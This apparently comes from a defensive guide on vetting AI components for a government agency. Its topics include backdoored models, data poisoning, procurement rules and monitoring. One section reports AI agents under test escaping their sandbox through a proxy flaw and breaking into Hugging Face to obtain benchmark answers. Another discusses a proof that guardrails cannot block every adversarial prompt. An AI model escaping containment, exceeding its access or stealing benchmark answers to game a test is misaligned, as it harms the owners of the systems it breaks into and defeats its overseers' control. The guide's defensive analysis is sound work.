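4. Look for a restriction that would limit the harm.
5. Compare the restricted component with the alternatives, including doing without it.

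The best restrictions work even if nobody detects the fault. Suppose the letter-sorting model has a backdoor that puts certain appeals last in the queue. If ordinary code outside the model sends a clerk every letter that has waited two working days, the backdoor can delay an appeal by only two working days, whatever its trigger.

That rule would not stop the model from sending an appeal to the wrong office. The agency could also run a plain text search on each letter before it reaches the model, and give clerks any that contain words like "appeal" or "tribunal". Say 4,000 of its 200,000 letters a year are appeals, and the search finds 95% of them along with 4,000 other letters. Clerks would then sort 7,800 letters by hand, or about 31 per working day, and 200 appeals would still reach the model.

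Replacing a component makes sense if another has fewer unknowns and acceptable drawbacks. A model with documented training data might be one percentage point less accurate, which would mean 2,000 more misrouted letters a year. The agency might accept that for appeals but not for routine post. If a component could do serious harm, no restriction would limit that harm, and no replacement is better, the agency should refuse it.

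Applied to several components, including two that the agency has only considered, the results might be:

| Component | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Base model for sorting | Accept with restrictions | Some threats are unknown, but clerks can handle most appeals |
| Library that draws charts | Accept with restrictions | Safe enough on a separate machine that holds only monthly totals |
| Handwriting reader in a pickle file | Replace | A similar model is available in safetensors format |
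| Model that writes decisions on appeals | Refuse | A hidden fault could cost people their rights, and clerks can do the work |

### The decision record

A senior official should make the decision, because the staff who chose the model may be reluctant to give it up. With invented details, the record for the base model might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Example-Text-Small 2.0; full hash of the stored copy attached |
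| Decision | Accept with restrictions, 1 December 2026 |
| Permitted use | Sorting letters in the post room |
| Evidence | Valid signature; safetensors file; no backdoor found by a search that misses about 11% to 26% of simple ones |
| Unknown | Training data; other kinds of backdoor |
| Restrictions | Text search for appeals; two-day limit on waiting; no outside connection |
| Alternatives considered | A documented model that is one point less accurate; sorting by hand |
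| Remaining risk | About 200 appeals a year reach the model, which could misroute them |
| Accepted by | Director of correspondence |
| Next review | 1 June 2027, or sooner if the publisher's account changes hands or someone finds a way round the backdoor search |
| If withdrawn | Clerks sort by hand while staff fine-tune the documented model |

The approval depends on the restrictions, so it should lapse if someone switches off the text search. It also covers only one use. The agency's other system, which summarises complaints with the same base model, needs its own record because different faults would matter there.

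### Contract terms and what can replace them

A contract can give a buyer some protection. TechInformed lists examples from the guidance by the NSA and its allies, including limits on training with customer data, separate cloud locations, audit rights, continuity requirements and an agreed division of responsibilities. The agencies also advise buyers to assess how a vendor handles vulnerabilities and to keep monitoring the vendor after signing.

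A free component comes with none of these promises, but the agency can replace some of them.

| Contract term | Substitute for a free component |
|---|---|
| No training on the customer's data | Run a stored copy on a server with no outside connection |
| Separate cloud location | Use the agency's own server |
| Audit rights | Inspect and test the files |
| Continuity of service | Keep copies of the model, libraries and licence, and test a second choice |
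| Division of responsibilities | Assign every task to a named member of staff |
| Notice of flaws and breaches | Follow the project's announcements and check vulnerability databases |

Running the model on an isolated server protects the privacy of letters better than a contract does, because the model has no way to send them out. A customer who sends letters to an outside service has to trust the vendor not to train on them. Inspecting the model's files is a much weaker substitute for audit rights, because it will not show how the publisher trained the model. An agency that needs this assurance could pay a company to supply and support a model, so that it has somebody to hold responsible.

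Contracts for hosted models should also cover version changes. The agency could ask the provider to give notice before replacing a version, and to keep the old version available long enough for the agency to repeat its tests on the new one.

### Federal procurement rules

M-25-21, one of two memoranda on AI that OMB issued in April 2025, covers how agencies use AI, whether or not they bought it. It set minimum practices for "high-impact" uses, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to comply or stop the use. The agency with the letters would have to decide whether sorting appeals counts as high-impact, since the model doesn't rule on them but could cause someone to miss a deadline.

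In the companion memorandum on purchasing, M-25-22, OMB told agencies to write contracts that permanently bar vendors from training commercial or public AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. It also told them to avoid dependence on a single vendor, for example by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. A free download involves no purchase, so these rules would have little effect on the letter-sorting model.

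Two later memoranda are less directly about AI security. M-26-04, from December 2025, sets terms for buying language models, but the terms concern truthfulness and political neutrality. M-26-05, the January 2026 memorandum that left bills of materials optional, also ended the government-wide requirement for software producers to attest to secure development practices, so each agency now decides what assurance to ask for.

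Congress went further for defence in the authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1512 requires the Department of Defense to have a department-wide AI security policy that covers supply chain attacks, tampering with models and malicious code in model files. Section 1513 requires a security framework for the AI that the department acquires. The framework must address data poisoning and draw on NIST's SP 800 series, and the department must put its requirements into contracts. Section 1532 bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, with some exceptions.

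The General Services Administration, which runs many government-wide contracts, sought comments in June 2026 on a draft clause about safeguarding data in AI systems. Neither the memoranda nor the defence act specifies a test for backdoors or an acceptable error rate, so an agency that complies with them must still make the hardest technical judgements itself.

### A shared repository of checked components

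Lohn's proposed repository would save agencies from repeating one another's checks. It would also prevent some mistakes made before testing, such as downloading the wrong library. In typosquatting, an attacker gives a malicious library nearly the same name as a popular one and waits for people to mistype the popular name. A repository that accepted only checked components could exclude these lookalikes. Lohn reports at least 40 cases of typosquatting on PyPI from 2017 to 2020, one of which drew over half a million downloads. In 2016 an undergraduate used the technique to infect 23 US government accounts and two military ones.

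Lohn's brief assigns the guidelines and measures to NIST but does not name an operator for the repository. NIST has experience testing models, but the operator would also have to remove bad components at night and on weekends. NIST could define the tests, independent laboratories could run them, and CISA, which already warns agencies about flaws that attackers are exploiting, could publish the results and announce withdrawals. The Department of Defense could keep its own copy for national security systems.

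Checking new versions would take a lot of staff time. TensorFlow's security page listed two vulnerabilities for 2019 and 34 for 2020, according to Lohn. If a repository held 5,000 components with an average of six new versions a year, its staff would have to check 30,000 versions a year. At two hours each, that would take 60,000 hours, or about 35 full-time staff, and two hours isn't long enough for a serious search for backdoors. The operator could scan every release automatically and save the detailed tests for new base models. It would also need a fast process for approving security fixes, or cautious users would be stuck with versions that have known flaws.

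The other problem is concentration. If every agency took the same approved model from one repository, a missed backdoor could affect them all, and an intruder in the repository might be able to replace files for everyone at once. Lohn's example of concentration is Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption tool that a handful of volunteers maintained. At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable.

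Lohn's fallback, a list of hashes, is a better place to start. Agencies would download components from the usual hubs and check their hashes against the list. Several organisations could hold signed copies of the list, which would make a false entry easier to notice. The list could include test results and withdrawal notices, and the operator would need to store only files that might disappear from their original site. A backdoor could still be missed, but approving at least two unrelated models for each common task would reduce the damage.

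### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the hub's dataset processing to run code on one of the company's machines. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. An autonomous system of AI agents carried out the entire attack, but Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered it.

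OpenAI (2026) said five days later that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal proxy that stored packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the benchmark's solutions and broke in to obtain them. OpenAI later said that it had never intended to release the prototype and had deactivated it.

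Hugging Face published a technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which summarises the timeline and its later corrections, dates the first recovered action to 9 July and the entry into Hugging Face's production systems to 11 July. The company cut off access on 13 July. Investigators recovered 17,613 actions.

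The agents accessed five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the benchmark. They also reached an internal database, service credentials and a few source code repositories. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys, but the agents still opened one stored secret that contained 136 keys.

The agents also obtained write permissions, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped and described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". It gave a weaker assurance for public models and datasets, saying only that it had found no evidence of tampering. Users who had recorded a file's hash before 11 July could check whether the file had changed.

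Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. The attack also gives an agency reason to process unfamiliar datasets on an isolated machine, as it would a pickle file. An agency that keeps approved packages on an internal proxy needs to patch and monitor that proxy, because OpenAI's models escaped through one.

Preparing for the investigation also matters. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model on its own servers also kept the stolen credentials from leaving its systems. A small agency might not be able to run such a model, but it could arrange outside help in advance.

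This was one unusual test with reduced safeguards, so it is weak evidence of how often hubs will suffer such attacks. It does show that an intruder can get into a large hub through a dataset, and that the operator may need some time to work out what the intruder changed.

### What NIST's proof shows about one-time approval

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev (2025) concludes from a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails, the rules and filters that block unacceptable prompts, can protect a language model against every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof in June 2026 as support for replacing "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updates.

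The proof adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement. It goes roughly as follows:

1. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words.
2. Choose a large number *n*. Only finitely many computer programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. For infinitely many unacceptable prompts, then, every program that prints them is longer than *n*.
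3. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could search through prompts and proofs until it found such a case, then print the prompt.
4. The search program needs only about log₂ *n* bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount for its instructions. If *n* is a million, log₂ *n* is about 20. The program is therefore shorter than *n*, yet it prints a prompt that no program this short can print.
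5. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never prove the statement, although it is true of infinitely many prompts.

The statement the checker cannot prove is about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev infers that some harmful prompts will evade any guardrails, but this needs a further argument, because a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, a filter that blocked every prompt would stop every harmful one, though it would also make the system useless.

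Vassilev's practical argument is more convincing. People can phrase the same request in endless ways, and real models accept prompts so long that nobody could test every possible one. He also cites tests in which attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded. An agency therefore has good reason not to treat a chatbot's guardrails as permanently safe after they pass one evaluation, but it can't determine from this argument how often they will fail or how long an approval should last.

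The proof covers attacks through prompts, but not poisoned data, backdoors or altered files. For example, a new prompt does not make a SHA-256 hash check less reliable. The letter-sorting model can only name an office, so an attacker could extract little forbidden information from it, although someone might still word a letter to mislead it.

Vassilev's proof also gives attackers no method for finding the prompts that work. He recommends that defenders search for new attacks themselves, update the guardrails against each one, and plan to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding another attack require more resources than attackers have.

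### What to monitor after acceptance

For the letter-sorting system, staff would have to watch the components, the model's results and the evidence behind the approval. They can automate much of this:

- **Files:** compare the hashes of the model and libraries with the approved ones at every start.
- **Libraries:** check daily for new vulnerabilities and for reports of malicious releases.
- **Publishers:** look for withdrawn versions, security notices and changes of account ownership.
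- **Connections:** raise an alarm if the server tries to contact an outside address.
- **Results:** have clerks check a random sample, and watch for sudden changes in the number of letters each office receives.
- **Tests:** repeat the backdoor search when a better one becomes available.

An alarm needs a threshold. Suppose the model normally misroutes 5% of letters and clerks check 200 a week, so they expect to find about ten mistakes. If staff investigate whenever there are 17 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate doubles to 10%, each weekly check will have about an 80% chance of triggering an investigation.

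Random samples are much worse at finding a rare backdoor. Clerks would check about 5% of the year's letters. If a trigger affected 20 appeals a year, the samples would have about a one in three chance of missing all of them, and a single late appeal might look like an ordinary mistake. The two-day limit on waiting is therefore necessary however carefully staff monitor the results. Staff should also record complaints about late or lost letters, because several from the same charity could reveal a pattern that the samples miss.

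### Withdrawing a bad dataset or model

Staff can often replace a bad library with another version. A dataset is harder to withdraw, because deleting the files doesn't remove their influence on models already trained on them. In December 2023, the non-profit group LAION took down LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images, after Stanford researchers found links to suspected child abuse material in it. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024, but neither step changed the models already trained on the original.

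Suppose somebody discovers the 200 poisoned "amber lantern" letters in the agency's public dataset. The agency could respond as follows:

1. Mark that version as withdrawn in the inventory and block further training on it.
2. Stop using the affected model and have clerks sort the letters.
3. Search the inventory for other models trained on the dataset, and for any models built from those.
4. Keep isolated copies of the dataset, the model and the logs for investigators.
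5. Find the letters that the model has already sorted and correct any mistakes.
6. Remove the poisoned letters, check the rest, and fine-tune the original base model again.
7. Warn the dataset's publisher, the hub and other known users.

Retraining should start from the original base model. Training the affected model further on clean letters would be quicker, but the backdoor might survive. The agency can correct past mistakes only if its logs record which model version sorted each letter and where the letter went, so staff need to set up this logging before the system goes into use.

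A fault in the base model would be more disruptive because the agency would have to replace the model in both the sorting and complaint systems, then repeat the fine-tuning and testing for each. Fine-tuning on 20,000 letters is fairly cheap, but a company that trained a large model from scratch might be unable to afford a second attempt. The company could try to repair the model, but triggers in language models often survived repair in TrojAI, so restricting or retiring the model would be safer.

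Developers can make a component easier to withdraw by planning ahead. For example, they could divide the training data into ten parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions by vote. If the bad records were all in one part, only one model would need retraining. However, each model would learn from less data, so the combined system might be less accurate.

### Preparing for incidents

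NIST's current guidance, SP 800-61 Revision 3, treats incident response as part of an organisation's wider management of security risk (Edwards, 2025, *NIST Updates Guidance on Incident Response Recommendations for CRM*). In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants, who considered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

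NIST's workshop report, *Workshop on AI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026), lists several areas for further work: updates to SP 800-61, help for model developers in preparing for incidents, better monitoring and evidence collection, and more information sharing. Participants also wanted clearer responsibilities for developers, the organisations that deploy models, and users. NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned lines of work, one on cyberattacks against AI and the other on misuse and malfunctions that cause harm, particularly to national security and public safety.

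Until NIST finishes this work, the agency's own plan should name the person who can switch the model off, a deputy for nights and weekends, and the clerks who will take over the sorting.
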